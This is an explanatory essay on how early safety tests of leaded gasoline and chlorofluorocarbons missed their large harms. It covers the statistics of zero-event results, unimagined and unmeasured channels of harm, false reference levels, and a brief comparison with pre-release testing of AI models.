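# Harms that safety tests did not measure: chlorofluorocarbons, leaded gasoline and the testing of AI

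## What a safety test can and cannot rule out

American companies began selling two industrial chemicals, tetraethyl lead in 1923 and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930. Researchers examined both for health dangers and found no reason to keep them off sale. Both later turned out to do harm on a very large scale, in ways the early tests did not measure. The two cases have become common examples in arguments about how much a safety test can establish, first for chemicals and more recently for artificial intelligence (AI).

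Thomas Midgley led the work on both chlorofluorocarbons and leaded gasoline for General Motors. He used tetraethyl lead, a compound of one lead atom and four small hydrocarbon groups, to stop engine knock, the pinging and jerky running that happens when fuel burns unevenly in the cylinder. Knock wastes fuel and damages engines, and it gets worse as compression rises, so it also made more powerful cars harder to build. *Thomas Midgley And The Law Of Unintended Consequences*, published in Invention & Technology, reports that one part of the additive in 1,360 parts of gasoline stopped knock completely. The share of gasoline sold in the United States that contained tetraethyl lead rose from less than 7 percent in 1929 to close to 80 percent ten years later.

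CFCs are stable compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Refrigerators of the 1920s ran on ammonia, methyl chloride or sulfur dioxide, and a leak could poison a household. In 1928 Midgley's team made dichlorodifluoromethane, a CFC later sold as Freon 12, which boils at a temperature suited to refrigeration, does not burn and is not toxic in ordinary use. After the Second World War manufacturers also put CFCs into spray cans. Invention & Technology points out that this use had never occurred to Midgley. Spray cans released far more of the gas than refrigerators did.

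Cars burning leaded gasoline release lead into air and dust. The lead then gets into people's blood, where small amounts over years damage the brain, especially in children. CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from the ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer.

### The vocabulary of testing

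Toxicologists distinguish a hazard from a risk. The European Commission's *The Second Report on Harmonisation of Risk Assessment Procedures* defines a hazard as a thing's inherent potential to cause an adverse effect, and a risk as the probability and severity of that effect after exposure under defined conditions. A sealed can of tetraethyl lead is as hazardous as an open one, but it poses much less risk to a person standing next to it.

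The *Glossary* of the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry defines exposure, roughly, as contact with a substance by swallowing it, breathing it or getting it on the skin. Dose is the amount a person is exposed to over some period, often given in milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. The agency calls an exposure acute if it lasts up to 14 days, chronic if it lasts 365 days or more, and intermediate if it falls between. Effects are also called acute if they come on quickly and chronic if they build up or persist over a long time. Tetraethyl lead can have both kinds of effect. Workers who breathed the concentrated compound became delirious within days and some died, while a child living beside a busy road took in tiny amounts for years and never looked ill.

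An endpoint is the specific effect that a test looks for, such as death, a change in blood cells or a lower IQ score. Since one chemical can have many effects, regulators often work from the most sensitive endpoint, the one that appears at the lowest exposure. They find the highest dose at which that effect does not appear and use it to derive a tolerable daily intake. GreenFacts' *Endpoint* states that a limit set in this way "will also ensure protection against all other adverse effects." This reasoning holds if the testers measured the most sensitive effect. If a chemical harms the brain at a lower dose than it harms the blood, and the testers looked only at blood, the limit may not protect the brain.

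The last term, "channel of harm", means the causal path from a product to an injury. For leaded gasoline, the path leads from exhaust to air and dust, then to lungs and stomach, then to blood and brain. ATSDR uses a similar concept, the "exposure pathway", which consists of a source, a medium that carries the substance, a place where people meet it, a route into the body, and the people themselves. Lead fits that scheme well. CFCs don't, because the skin cancer they cause through ozone loss comes from sunlight and can affect people who have never been near a CFC. A complete list of the places where people come into contact with Freon, which were kitchens, repair shops and later bathrooms, would not have revealed this harm. A channel of harm therefore includes paths on which the product never touches the person it injures.

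### What a clean result covers

A test that finds no harm rules it out only for the endpoints that the testers measured, at the doses and over the durations they used, in subjects like theirs. In his best-known demonstration, at a meeting of the American Chemical Society in 1930, Midgley inhaled a lungful of Freon vapour and gently exhaled it towards a lit candle, which went out. Invention & Technology credits him with showing "with a single act" that the gas was neither poisonous nor flammable. As a test, the demonstration had one adult subject, a dose of one lungful and a duration of seconds, and its endpoints were collapse and fire. It is fair evidence that one breath of Freon does not make a man collapse immediately, but it is not evidence about the effects on a repairman who breathes the gas daily for ten years, or about where the gas goes after it is released.

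Even for an endpoint that the testers did measure, a count of zero leaves room for a good deal of harm. Suppose that doctors examine 250 people who have used a new product, look for one particular illness, and find no case. Call the true risk of the illness p. The chance that any one person escapes it is 1 − p, so the chance that all 250 escape it, if the cases are independent, is (1 − p)^250. How large could p be before such a run of luck became implausible? Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5 percent chance:

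(1 − p)^250 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.0119.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the 95 percent upper bound on the risk is about 3/n for a study of n people. This shortcut is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who were claiming zero deaths, or even zero complications, from keyhole operations, and said it was valid for n above 30. For the 250 people here, the upper bound is 3/250, or 1.2 percent.

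If 100 million people use the product, a risk of 1.2 percent means 1.2 million cases. A study in which nobody fell ill is compatible with that number.

The figure is only an upper bound; the true number may well be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on this kind of data, warns that using the upper bound in later calculations to be conservative may backfire, and recommends combining the data with what is already known about the risk. But a study of 250 people can also easily miss risks smaller than 1.2 percent. If the true risk were one in a thousand, the study would still find no cases about 78 percent of the time, and there would be 100,000 cases among 100 million users. To lower the upper bound to one in 100,000, the doctors would need to study 300,000 people without finding a single case.

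This assumes that the 250 resemble the 100 million in age and health and get the same dose for as long. It also assumes that the doctors recognise every case, which matters more than it may seem. Even if they do, findings in 250 working men may not hold for infants.

Suppose the examination catches only a fraction s of the cases, because the illness is mild or because most cases develop after the study ends. The chance of a clean result is then (1 − sp)^n, and the ceiling on the risk rises from 3/n to about 3/(ns). If the doctors catch one case in ten, the ceiling for 250 people rises from 1.2 percent to 12 percent. If nobody looks for the effect and nobody would notice it, s is zero and a clean result is certain whatever the risk. The study then puts no limit on the risk of that effect, however many people it includes, even if it limits the risk of another illness to 1.2 percent.

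The statisticians' rule of three applies only to an event that someone is already concerned about. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* quotes the rule's originator, Hanley, who wrote of patients who did not show "the event about which we are concerned". Beliefs about an effect that no one measured must come from outside the study, such as from chemistry or experience with similar substances. Such knowledge can be quite strong, as it was for lead, which physicians had known since ancient times to be a poison.

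Testers do notice obvious harms they were not looking for. Doctors who are checking blood cells will still notice if their subjects die suddenly, so s is rarely zero for sudden death. It is close to zero for harm that is slow, slight in each person, easy to attribute to something else, or far away from the people being examined. Lead's effect on the brain is slow, slight in each person and easy to attribute to other causes, while ozone loss is slow and happens far from anyone being examined.

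### Three ways to miss a harm

A test can miss a harm because its designers did not think of the path by which it occurs. CFCs are the standard example of such an unimagined channel. *Invention & Technology* notes that scientists knew little about the ozone layer when Midgley's team made Freon, and that chemists did not work out the reactions that destroy it until 1974. *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency's case studies of hazards that regulators handled late or badly, distinguishes risk (known impacts, known probabilities), uncertainty (known impacts, unknown probabilities) and ignorance (unknown impacts, and therefore unknown probabilities). Its examples of ignorance are CFCs before 1974 and the asbestos cancer mesothelioma before 1959. More care within the existing tests would not have helped with CFCs, because exposing animals to Freon could not reveal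 its effect on ozone, however many animals were used or however long they were exposed.

A different failure occurs when someone has named a channel of harm but the test still does not measure it, as happened with leaded gasoline. Alice Hamilton of Harvard and Yandell Henderson of Yale pressed the question of public health in the 1920s. In January 1926 an expert committee found "no good grounds" for a ban, on condition that its investigation continue. According to *Ethyl*, a history of the conflict over the additive, no independent body ever continued it. In the European Environment Agency's terms, this was uncertainty, not ignorance. To test for a channel nobody has imagined, a tester needs an idea that may not exist yet. Once someone has named the channel, testers know what to look for, but they may still lack the instruments, money, years of follow-up or will to measure it.

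The boundary between these two kinds of miss is not perfectly sharp, because it depends on how specific a worry must be to count as naming a channel. Anyone in 1930 could have correctly remarked that a gas that never breaks down must end up somewhere, but a toxicologist would not have known from that remark what to measure.

The remaining way to miss a harm is to use a false reference level. Testers may measure the right substance in the right people and still see nothing, because the pollution under study has already raised the "normal" value they use for comparison. Suppose the natural level of a metal in blood is 1 unit, city residents carry 20 because of traffic, and garage workers carry 22. A study that compares the garage workers with other residents would find an excess of 10 percent and report that the job adds little. Yet the garage workers carry 22 times the natural level, and the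 comparison group carries 20 times. Any injury from the metal would also be almost equally common in both groups, so a comparison of their health would show little difference.

This happened with lead. For decades scientists treated the amounts they found in ordinary people as natural, when much of that lead had come from industry and gasoline. ATSDR's definition of a background level still allows this confusion, because it covers both the average or expected amount of a substance in a particular environment and the amount that typically occurs naturally. Where pollution has reached everyone, these amounts are very different. The European Environment Agency's three states of knowledge have no obvious place for this error, because someone with a false reference level believes that the impacts and probabilities are both known, and would classify the matter as risk. A false reference level can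 also make matters worse when a channel of harm has been named but not measured, because a measurement then seems to address the danger that a critic raised.

### Why AI researchers cite these cases

Developers test AI models before release mainly against a list of hazard categories, such as help with biological weapons, and a clean result has the same limits as one in toxicology. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the point that evaluators have to know which capabilities to investigate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites CFCs as a harm that people caused without realizing the consequences. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay on why trial and error may not be enough to make AI safe, uses leaded gasoline as its example instead, because a test would have had to run for decades and at large scale to show the problem. That reasonably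 describes how slowly the damage appeared, but the essay also calls the problems with leaded gasoline "nonobvious", which fits CFCs much better. Lead was a known poison, and public-health scientists had objected to its use in gasoline by 1925.

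## Tests of tetraethyl lead, 1922 to 1926

In October 1922, four months before the first leaded gasoline went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that tetraethyl lead could become "a serious menace to the public health." He expected lead oxide dust from exhaust to hang low over busy streets. *A 'Gift of God'?*, a 1985 history by Rosner and Markowitz, uses officials' letters to describe the government's response. The Assistant Surgeon General wanted the service to run experiments. The director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year, and that ordinary use of the fuel would show whether there was a risk. He suggested relying on industry for data.

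Surgeon General Hugh Cumming then asked the chairman of DuPont, the chemical company that would make the additive, whether anyone had considered its effects on public health. Thomas Midgley, the additive's inventor, replied that the question had received "very serious consideration" although "no actual experimental data has been taken." He nevertheless expected the average street to have too little lead to detect. Sales began in Dayton, Ohio, on 1 February 1923.

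The division director's argument was sound for harms that are quick and easy to recognise, but not for slow ones.

### The Bureau of Mines experiments

In the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925), Cumming later explained that the service had no funds for an investigation. General Motors instead paid the Bureau of Mines, a federal agency with laboratories in Pittsburgh, to do the work. Rosner and Markowitz show that the terms became more restrictive over time. The first agreement, in September 1923, left the bureau fairly free to report its final conclusions, though General Motors had asked it to keep progress reports from the press. By June 1924 the company had added a right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the new Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which sold the additive, asked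 for and got the right to approve them as well. Bureau officials avoided the word "lead" even in letters to each other, in case of leaks.

The sponsor's veto is a good reason to distrust the results, but it does not prove that anyone altered them. R. R. Sayers, who presented the bureau's work in 1925, reported several findings that the company can't have welcomed.

For the main experiment, the bureau's team ran an engine on leaded gasoline as sold to drivers, which contained about one part of tetraethyl lead in 1,300, and fed the diluted exhaust into a chamber holding animals. The team adjusted the carburettor so that the exhaust contained about 2 percent carbon monoxide instead of the usual 7, because the usual amount would have poisoned the animals before the lead could. About 28 percent of the lead that could have reached the chamber air was suspended in it. The rest stuck in the engine,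 exhaust pipe and muffler, or came out in pieces too large to stay airborne.

The researchers compared the animals' growth with that of unexposed controls. They also looked for loss of appetite, for the dark line that lead can leave on the gums, and for other usual signs of lead poisoning, and they analysed the bodies of animals that died or that they killed. A second experiment used fuel with five times the normal amount of additive, and another tested the vapour of unburned gasoline. The U.S. Public Health Service proceedings give these results:

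| Exposure | Animals | Length | Signs of poisoning | Lead stored in the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaust, commercial fuel | Monkeys, dogs, rabbits, guinea pigs, pigeons | 188 sessions of 3 or 6 hours over about 8 months | None | None detected |
| Exhaust, five times the additive | The same species, including some of the same animals | 206 sessions of 3 or 6 hours | None | Guinea pigs and rabbits in the 3-hour group; some animals of every species in the 6-hour group |
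| Vapour of commercial leaded gasoline | Guinea pigs | Repeated sessions of 1 to 3 hours | Inactivity and weight loss at the highest concentration | Yes, at the higher concentrations |

In the fivefold experiment, stored lead rose roughly in proportion to total exposure time. An animal could therefore look healthy, eat well and grow normally while lead built up inside it. Whether the buildup was harmful depended on the lead's later effects, which the experiment did not measure.

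### What the companies' own doctors wrote

General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed a joint medical committee in the summer of 1924, with one physician from each company. In its preliminary report that August, the Tetraethyl Lead Committee (1924) listed the danger to workers handling the concentrated liquid, the possible danger from exhaust in garages, and a possible "accumulative hazard for the general public" from long use of the fuel. It called the public hazard by far its most difficult problem, but its "present opinion" was that the risk was unlikely ever to become very serious. One reason it gave was that people did not generally regard minute traces of lead in the body as harmful, and some scientists thought they might even be normal.

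More than a year after sales began, the manufacturers' physicians identified a way that leaded gasoline could slowly harm the public, and admitted that reliable data would take considerable time to collect. They also thought that tests by outside bodies would be "much more convincing for the general public," and arranged for further work at the Bureau of Mines and at Columbia University.

### The deaths of 1924

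Two months later, men began dying at Standard Oil's Bayway works in New Jersey. Rosner and Markowitz report that between 26 and 30 October 1924, five of the 49 workers in the processing plant died and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Workers at DuPont's plant in Deepwater called it "the House of the Butterflies" because poisoned men hallucinated insects in the air.

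By April 1925 the companies' doctors had counted 138 reported cases of poisoning and 13 deaths at three plants, according to the Committee upon the Medical Aspects of Tetraethyl Lead Poisoning's *Progress Report No. VI* (1925). That count was almost certainly too low, because DuPont had given the committee no formal statistics and the *New York Times* had found more than 300 cases at Deepwater alone. Some men were poisoned after very little contact. Two of those poisoned at Bayway had only walked through the plant on the way to other work, and one patient had worked only on a ventilator in the roof.

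The doctors also had trouble recognising the poisoning. Midgley told the 1925 conference that his staff had first watched for the symptoms of ordinary lead poisoning, which appeared only after a man was already seriously ill. The medical examiner who performed four of the autopsies found nothing visible in one body that pointed to lead, unless one knew the man's job. These were cases of massive exposure to the pure compound. Harm from a much smaller dose would have been far harder to trace in a person with no known contact with lead.

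On the day after the fifth Bayway death, the Bureau of Mines released its preliminary findings on exhaust. The *New York Times* headline began "No Peril to Public Seen in Ethyl Gas." The deaths and the findings involved different exposures. The workers had absorbed concentrated tetraethyl lead, while the test animals had breathed its combustion products. New York City and several other authorities had meanwhile banned leaded gasoline.

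### Objections to the chamber

Henderson, the Yale physiologist, did not dispute the bureau's chemistry, but he objected that its experiment did not resemble a garage. In a February 1925 letter to the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group, he wrote that dust in a garage collects from week to week, whereas the experimenters blew so much air through their chamber that dust could not accumulate (Henderson, 1925). He proposed running exhaust through an empty room until as much dust had settled as in a real garage, then shutting off the engine and keeping animals there for a few weeks. He added that chemists were looking for ways to stop lead from caking in the muffler, and that success would improve the fuel but increase the hazard.

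Two days after Henderson wrote, Hamilton, an industrial toxicologist, asked Cumming for an inquiry by a public body "beyond suspicion." General Motors was paying for the bureau's study and had put the product on sale without waiting for the results. She thought workers would always doubt a finding of no harm made under those conditions.

At the conference in May, Henderson argued that Sayers had tested too low a concentration of lead. Sayers had given his animals about as much lead as would accompany four parts of carbon monoxide in 10,000 parts of air, a standard meant for a well-ventilated tunnel. Garages often had 10 or 12 parts, so Henderson wanted the lead figures multiplied by three or four. The fivefold experiment partly addresses his objection. Its air contained two and a half times as much lead as commercial fuel could produce if none of the lead stuck in the engine, or roughly nine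 times the level in the first experiment. The industry's position is supported by the absence of symptoms in any animal even at that level, but animals of every species stored lead under those conditions, which supports Henderson.

### The conference of 20 May 1925

Cumming brought together manufacturers, physicians, health officers and union representatives in Washington. He told them that the meeting was not a legal hearing, because no federal law let his service control the sale of such a substance, even if it proved harmful. Henderson said that the law would have covered gasoline if it had been a food.

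The companies had serious arguments for adding lead to gasoline. Charles Kettering, president of the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, said that ordinary driving used only about 5 percent of the energy in gasoline. He said higher compression could raise efficiency by at least half, but knock prevented it. Americans would burn 12 billion gallons that year. His researchers had tried iodine and aniline, which worked but were too scarce, and had found lead dozens of times more effective than any earlier additive. Frank Howard of Standard Oil called it an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments.

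The companies treated the dangers of making the additive as separate from those of selling leaded gasoline. They had withdrawn the small containers of concentrated fluid from some 17,000 pumps and now mixed the additive in bulk, so that garage staff handled only the diluted product. Drivers had bought about 300 million gallons of leaded gasoline in 27 months. The medical director of Standard Oil of Indiana had investigated some 40 alleged injuries and found mostly irritated eyes and skin, and no lead poisoning. Sales had been suspended two weeks before the meeting. Robert Kehoe, the Cincinnati physician who studied the additive for General Motors, promised in the U.S. Public Health Service proceedings that distribution would stop at once if anyone demonstrated an actual danger to the public, but said that such a valuable fuel should not be abandoned "on the basis of opinions."

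Kehoe's evidence came from 30 men in Dayton who had handled leaded gasoline or worked around cars that burned it, most of them for two years or more. He found no lead line on their gums and no stippling, the dotted red blood cells that often accompany lead absorption. But a sample of 30 could show none of these signs even if almost 10 percent of men with similar exposure developed them. The study was still better evidence about human exposure than tests on guinea pigs in a chamber.

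Three of the morning's findings struck Henderson "like mountain peaks." The first was that dust on the floor of the bureau's chamber, which Sayers had tested after six months without cleaning, was about 10 percent lead. Henderson took this as a forecast of the dust in garages, but he overreached, because the dust came from the experiment that used five times the normal amount of additive. The second was that Kehoe's unexposed guinea pigs had taken up lead, and the third was that tetraethyl lead passed through the skin.

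Lead accumulates in the body, so the danger of a new source depends on how much lead a person already carries. A house painter who can barely excrete lead as fast as he takes it in may fall ill from a small additional amount that would not harm someone else. The Ethyl corporation could say it was not responsible for the lead already in painters and printers, but Henderson replied that a public-health officer had to count all of it.

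He also estimated the dose in the street. If every car burned leaded gasoline, he reckoned, exhaust would carry about 1.4 milligrams of lead with each litre of carbon monoxide. A person breathes 4,000 to 5,000 litres of air in ten hours, and street air held about one part of carbon monoxide in 10,000:

4,500 litres × 1/10,000 × 1.4 mg ≈ 0.6 mg of lead.

Henderson put the dose at half a milligram a day. The toxicologist Kobert believed that one milligram taken daily would almost certainly cause distinct lead poisoning. Henderson acknowledged that lead trapped in the muffler would reduce his figure. If only the 28 percent that Sayers found in suspension reached the air, the dose would fall to around 0.15 milligrams, which was reassuring about distinct poisoning but not about other harms.

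Joseph Aub, who studied lead at Harvard, thought the conference should spend less time on the pure compound and its distribution and more on the lead that exhaust would spread over whole communities. He calculated 50,000 tons of lead annually from Kettering's forecast of 15 billion gallons of gasoline for the following year, which is consistent with the chemistry. He was not certain that the lead would poison anyone, but he wanted proof that it would not before sales resumed. Hamilton asked how anyone could control exposure across an entire country when it was hard enough to control in a single factory.

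Aub and Kehoe both accepted that the existing data were incomplete, and they disagreed mainly about the standard of proof. Kehoe wanted evidence of harm before giving up a valuable fuel, while Aub wanted evidence of safety before dispersing a known poison that nobody could collect again. Both standards had drawbacks. No one could have met Aub's in a year or two, and the evidence Kehoe required could only come from widespread exposure.

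### Kehoe's leaded controls

Kehoe had rubbed leaded gasoline on guinea pigs twice a week and kept an untreated group for comparison. Three animals from the more heavily dosed group contained 2.10, 2.10 and 2.55 milligrams of lead, and three untreated animals contained 2.00, 2.00 and 2.10 milligrams. He traced the lead in the untreated animals to a hurried move in bad weather, which had put the cages in a room where the company stored returned cans of concentrated fluid. He admitted that contaminated dust had ruined the experiment as a test of absorption, but insisted that such conditions had nothing to do with diluted gasoline. Henderson took the episode as an illustration of what happens when lead in any form is lying about.

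For his human controls, Kehoe recruited men through an employment agency in Columbus, Ohio, where he said no one had ever sold leaded gasoline, and asked them about any past work with lead. All the men he sampled, both exposed and unexposed, excreted lead. The exposed men averaged 1.57 milligrams per 100 grams of dried faeces, and the controls about 1.3. Kehoe concluded that he could not tell whether the exposed men had absorbed any lead from gasoline.

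Others disputed that lead was a normal finding. Aub said that his laboratory found none in the excreta of normal people, and none in the bones of 19 of 26 amputation patients. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who was working for the companies, also objected. Howard Haggard of Yale reasoned that people excrete lead only if they have been exposed to it, and blamed leaded gasoline for the lead in Kehoe's controls. He was right about exposure, but leaded gasoline was an unlikely source because none was on sale in their city.

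Nobody resolved the matter, which was difficult to do with the chemistry of the time. Aub warned that earlier analysts had mistaken manganese for lead, and Kehoe's colleague Graham Edgar agreed that an inexperienced chemist could not measure such small quantities reliably. Kehoe later argued that lead in the body was natural, and the geochemist Clair Patterson attacked this view in the 1960s.

Flinn's animal results deserved more attention than they got. He put rats on a wire screen above a pan of evaporating leaded gasoline for 22 hours a day, and after a week they contained an average of 4 milligrams of lead. Some rabbits that had leaded gasoline applied to their skin daily for about six months developed definite signs of lead poisoning. Flinn granted that nobody stands over a pool of gasoline for 20 hours, but he thought a person with comparable exposure was bound to absorb lead, and he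 doubted that the average doctor would recognise the symptoms.

### The committee of seven

The conference asked Cumming to appoint an independent committee. He chose seven scientists and physicians, under W. H. Howell of Johns Hopkins University, and asked for an answer by 1 January 1926 if possible. Their investigators examined 252 men, checking blood and faeces for signs of lead. Rosner and Markowitz list the groups:

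| Group | Men |
|---|---|
| City drivers in Dayton, unleaded gasoline | 36 |
| Drivers using leaded gasoline for about two years | 77 |
| Garage and filling-station workers, unleaded gasoline | 21 |
| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded gasoline | 57 |
| Workers in two factories with serious exposure to lead dust | 61 |

This design was far better than exposing animals in a chamber because it compared men in the same jobs with and without the additive, and included factory workers as an example of heavy exposure. *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) reported "slight storage of lead" but did not claim to have found recognisable poisoning from the fuel. By the rule of three, finding no cases among the 134 men exposed to leaded gasoline still allows a true risk of up to 2.2 percent. That limit applies only to illness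 that a doctor could recognise in a working man within about two years, so the study provided very little evidence about children.

The committee noted that lead dust seemed to build up wherever cars stood together, whether or not they used leaded gasoline. The 21 garage workers in the comparison group were therefore probably taking in lead too, which made the amount they carried a false reference level.

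On 17 January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded gasoline of the specified composition, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use. In the same letter, Howell and colleagues conceded that they had only had time to study relatively few people for a short period. They warned that wider use might create conditions unlike those they had examined, and that even slight storage of lead might eventually cause poisoning in susceptible people or "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character." They wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it under his supervision.

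No public body continued the studies. Rosner and Markowitz found that the Ethyl corporation and scientists it employed carried out the later ones. Kehoe, who led them, explained that since the committee had seen no immediate danger, the industry should bear the expense, subject to supervision by the Public Health Service. The committee had presented its finding as provisional, but the finding became a reason not to spend public money on checking it.

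### Channels named and channels measured

By January 1926 researchers knew that tetraethyl lead could kill workers who inhaled it or absorbed it through the skin, that animals could absorb lead from the vapour of leaded gasoline, and that animals stored lead from exhaust when the concentration was high enough. They had also found slight storage of lead in people. Clark, the companies' doctors, Henderson, Hamilton and Aub had all pointed out that lead from exhaust could reach the general public through city air and dust over many years.

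The tests traced that path only as far as lead in the body. No one followed people with small stores of lead for long enough to see whether they became ill. Neither the animal experiments nor the committee's survey tested learning or intelligence, where researchers half a century later began to find harm in children at low doses.

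## Toxicity tests of chlorofluorocarbons from 1928

Household refrigerators in the 1920s needed a fluid that boiled at a low temperature and condensed under moderate pressure. Chemistry World's *Which chemist's work has touched the most lives?* notes that ammonia, methyl chloride and sulfur dioxide were poisonous and corrosive, and that butane burned easily. Charles Kettering of General Motors wanted the company's Frigidaire division to have a gas with similar thermal properties that was neither poisonous nor explosive. Frigidaire's chief engineer took the request to Thomas Midgley.

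That request was more likely made in 1928 than in early 1930, the date given in EBSCO's short history of the invention. A government report on the gas's toxicity appeared in May 1930, after animal experiments that probably ran for up to eight weeks, which would have left little time if the request had come early that year.

### Why fluorine looked safe

Midgley and the chemist Albert Henne considered fluorine compounds as refrigerants partly because a reference work gave the wrong boiling point for carbon tetrafluoride. Fluorine is very poisonous, and so are many of its simple salts, but Invention & Technology explains that the carbon-fluorine bond appeared particularly stable. The two men made a series of compounds, measured their boiling points, flammability and toxicity, and settled on dichlorodifluoromethane, or CFC-12.

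Frank Bower of DuPont later quantified that stability in the Aerospace Medical Research Laboratory's *Proceedings of the 2nd Annual Conference on Environmental Toxicology* (1971). Breaking a carbon–chlorine bond in CFC-12 takes about 81 kilocalories per mole, and breaking a carbon–fluorine bond takes about 107. A molecule that the body cannot break down has fewer ways to cause injury, because many chlorine compounds do their damage when the body removes a chlorine atom and leaves a reactive fragment. Mustard gas works this way, and replacing its chlorine with fluorine makes it harmless because the fluorine stays attached.

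The argument is reasonable but has exceptions. *Fluorocarbon Toxicity and Biological Action* (Clayton, 1967) describes one, fluoroacetate, which is deadly because its carbon–fluorine bond does not break. Cells process it like ordinary acetate, turning it into a compound that blocks an enzyme they need to release energy. About a third of a milligram per kilogram of body weight is enough to kill a guinea pig. Clayton, a toxicologist at DuPont, concluded that there was no sound rule for predicting toxicity from chemical structure, so each compound had to be tested.

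The first animal test nearly gave a misleading result. Midgley's team needed antimony trifluoride to make the gas and had collected several bottles, probably the entire American supply. According to Salem Press, only one was pure, and the chemists happened to use it. Hamilton (1997) adds in *CFC development*, a Usenet post based on Midgley's articles, that the other bottles contained water and would have produced phosgene, a poison gas. The test animal survived. If an impurity had killed it, the team would probably have moved on to other substances.

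### The Bureau of Mines study

The Bureau of Mines, which had tested leaded exhaust for General Motors a few years earlier, also tested the new refrigerant. In *Toxicity of Dichloro-Difluoro Methane*, Sayers, Yant and colleagues (1930) noted that using the refrigerant in homes and public buildings would expose the public to the vapour of an organic fluorine compound for the first time. They thanked Midgley for suggesting the investigation, arranging Frigidaire's cooperation and advising them during the experiments. They also thanked Robert Kehoe, who had defended leaded gasoline at the 1925 conference, for advice on planning the work.

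In the main published experiment, dogs, monkeys and guinea pigs repeatedly breathed air containing 20 percent CFC-12. Clayton reports that the dogs and monkeys trembled and staggered. The National Research Council's *Freon 12*, a review of exposure limits for submarine crews, almost certainly lists the same experiment. It gives exposures of 7 to 8 hours a day for 3.5 to 56 days and records some deaths.

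The gas was therefore not inert in the body, although 20 percent is an extremely high concentration. Sayers and colleagues published before finishing their work. They were still measuring how lethal concentrations varied with time in animals and studying how people responded to concentrations thought to be safe. They nevertheless wrote that the compound was selected for commercial use based on these results and a preliminary study at another laboratory.

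Yant (1932), in *Toxicity Of Dichlorotetrafluoroethane*, called the toxicity of CFC-12 "remarkably low" and reported tests of a related refrigerant, CFC-114. According to Clayton's summary of that work, the effects varied considerably by species. Dogs breathing about 14 percent CFC-114 for eight hours a day had tremors and some convulsions for the first few days, then seemed to develop a tolerance. Guinea pigs showed none of these signs at that concentration. At 20 percent, the guinea pigs had convulsions but survived, while the dogs died.

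### The Underwriters' Laboratories tests

Underwriters' Laboratories, which tests products for fire and accident hazards, designed a study to compare refrigerants. *Fluorocarbon Toxicity*, a 1967 review for cosmetic chemists, describes the procedure. The testers put groups of 12 guinea pigs in chambers with different concentrations of a gas. They took out three surviving animals at a time, after 5 minutes, 30 minutes, one hour and two hours. They observed the animals or examined their vital organs over the next two to ten days.

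The tests simulated a sudden leak. A householder might breathe the gas before getting out of the kitchen, a repairman might work beside a broken pipe, and a firefighter might enter a building where a refrigeration system had burst. The shorter exposures represented someone who could leave at once, and the longer ones someone who was trapped or had to keep working. The tests represented a fire less completely, because the guinea pigs breathed gas that heat had not broken down. Bower told the 1971 conference that heating these compounds in air might produce phosgene.

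Testing the old refrigerants in the same way gave the results a useful scale. From studies between 1931 and 1941, the laboratory developed these classes:

| Class | Result in guinea pigs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Death or serious injury at 0.5–1 percent for 5 minutes | Sulfur dioxide |
| 2 | Death or serious injury at 0.5–1 percent for 30 minutes | Ammonia |
| 3 | Death or serious injury at 2–2.5 percent for 1 hour | Chloroform, carbon tetrachloride |
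| 4 | Death or serious injury at 2–2.5 percent for 2 hours | Methyl chloride |
| 5a | Between classes 4 and 6, without an exact definition | CFC-11, carbon dioxide |
| 6 | No injury at 20 percent for 2 hours | CFC-12, CFC-114 |

CFC-12 was much safer than sulfur dioxide if a refrigerator leaked into a closed kitchen. In a kitchen of 30 cubic metres, about 0.4 kilograms of sulfur dioxide would bring the air to 0.5 percent, the bottom of the range that killed or seriously injured guinea pigs in five minutes. Reaching 20 percent CFC-12 would take about 30 kilograms, far more than a household refrigerator held.

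The method could rank gases by acute danger but could not detect small risks. Only three animals in each group stayed for the full two hours. If none of the three was injured, the testers could be 95 percent confident only that the true risk at that concentration was no higher than 63 percent. The results are more convincing than this figure suggests because the testers used many concentrations and the gases differed so much. CFC-114's place in the safest class also depended on the use of guinea pigs, which tolerated it better than dogs did.

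### Longer exposures and new uses

For the first decade or so, toxicologists thought short inhalation tests were adequate for a refrigerant. Then companies began using CFCs in cosmetics, medicines and food, which exposed people to them in new ways. *Fluorocarbon Toxicity* reports that DuPont's Haskell Laboratory started feeding CFCs to rats in the 1950s. A single dose of 1,000 milligrams of CFC-12 per kilogram of body weight, the most the researchers could dissolve in oil and give, did not kill the rats. Ten daily doses of 430 milligrams per kilogram caused no visible illness or organ damage.

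*Biological Effects of Organic Fluorides*, a review published in 1963, described systematic toxicology of organic fluorine compounds, the wider class that includes chlorofluorocarbons, as "almost nonexistent." CFC-12 had by then been on sale for some thirty years.

The longest inhalation study of that decade kept rats, guinea pigs, monkeys, rabbits and dogs in air with 810 parts per million (about 0.08 percent) of CFC-12 continuously for 90 days. The National Research Council's *Fluorocarbon 12* gives the results, which Prendergast and colleagues published in 1967. Two of 15 rats died, compared with 7 of 304 controls. If the exposed rats had the controls' death rate, two or more would die about one time in twenty, so this is at most weak evidence that CFC-12 was harmful. One of 15 guinea pigs died, about the same rate as in the controls. The guinea pigs had small areas of dead liver tissue,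 but the researchers found no such damage in the other species.

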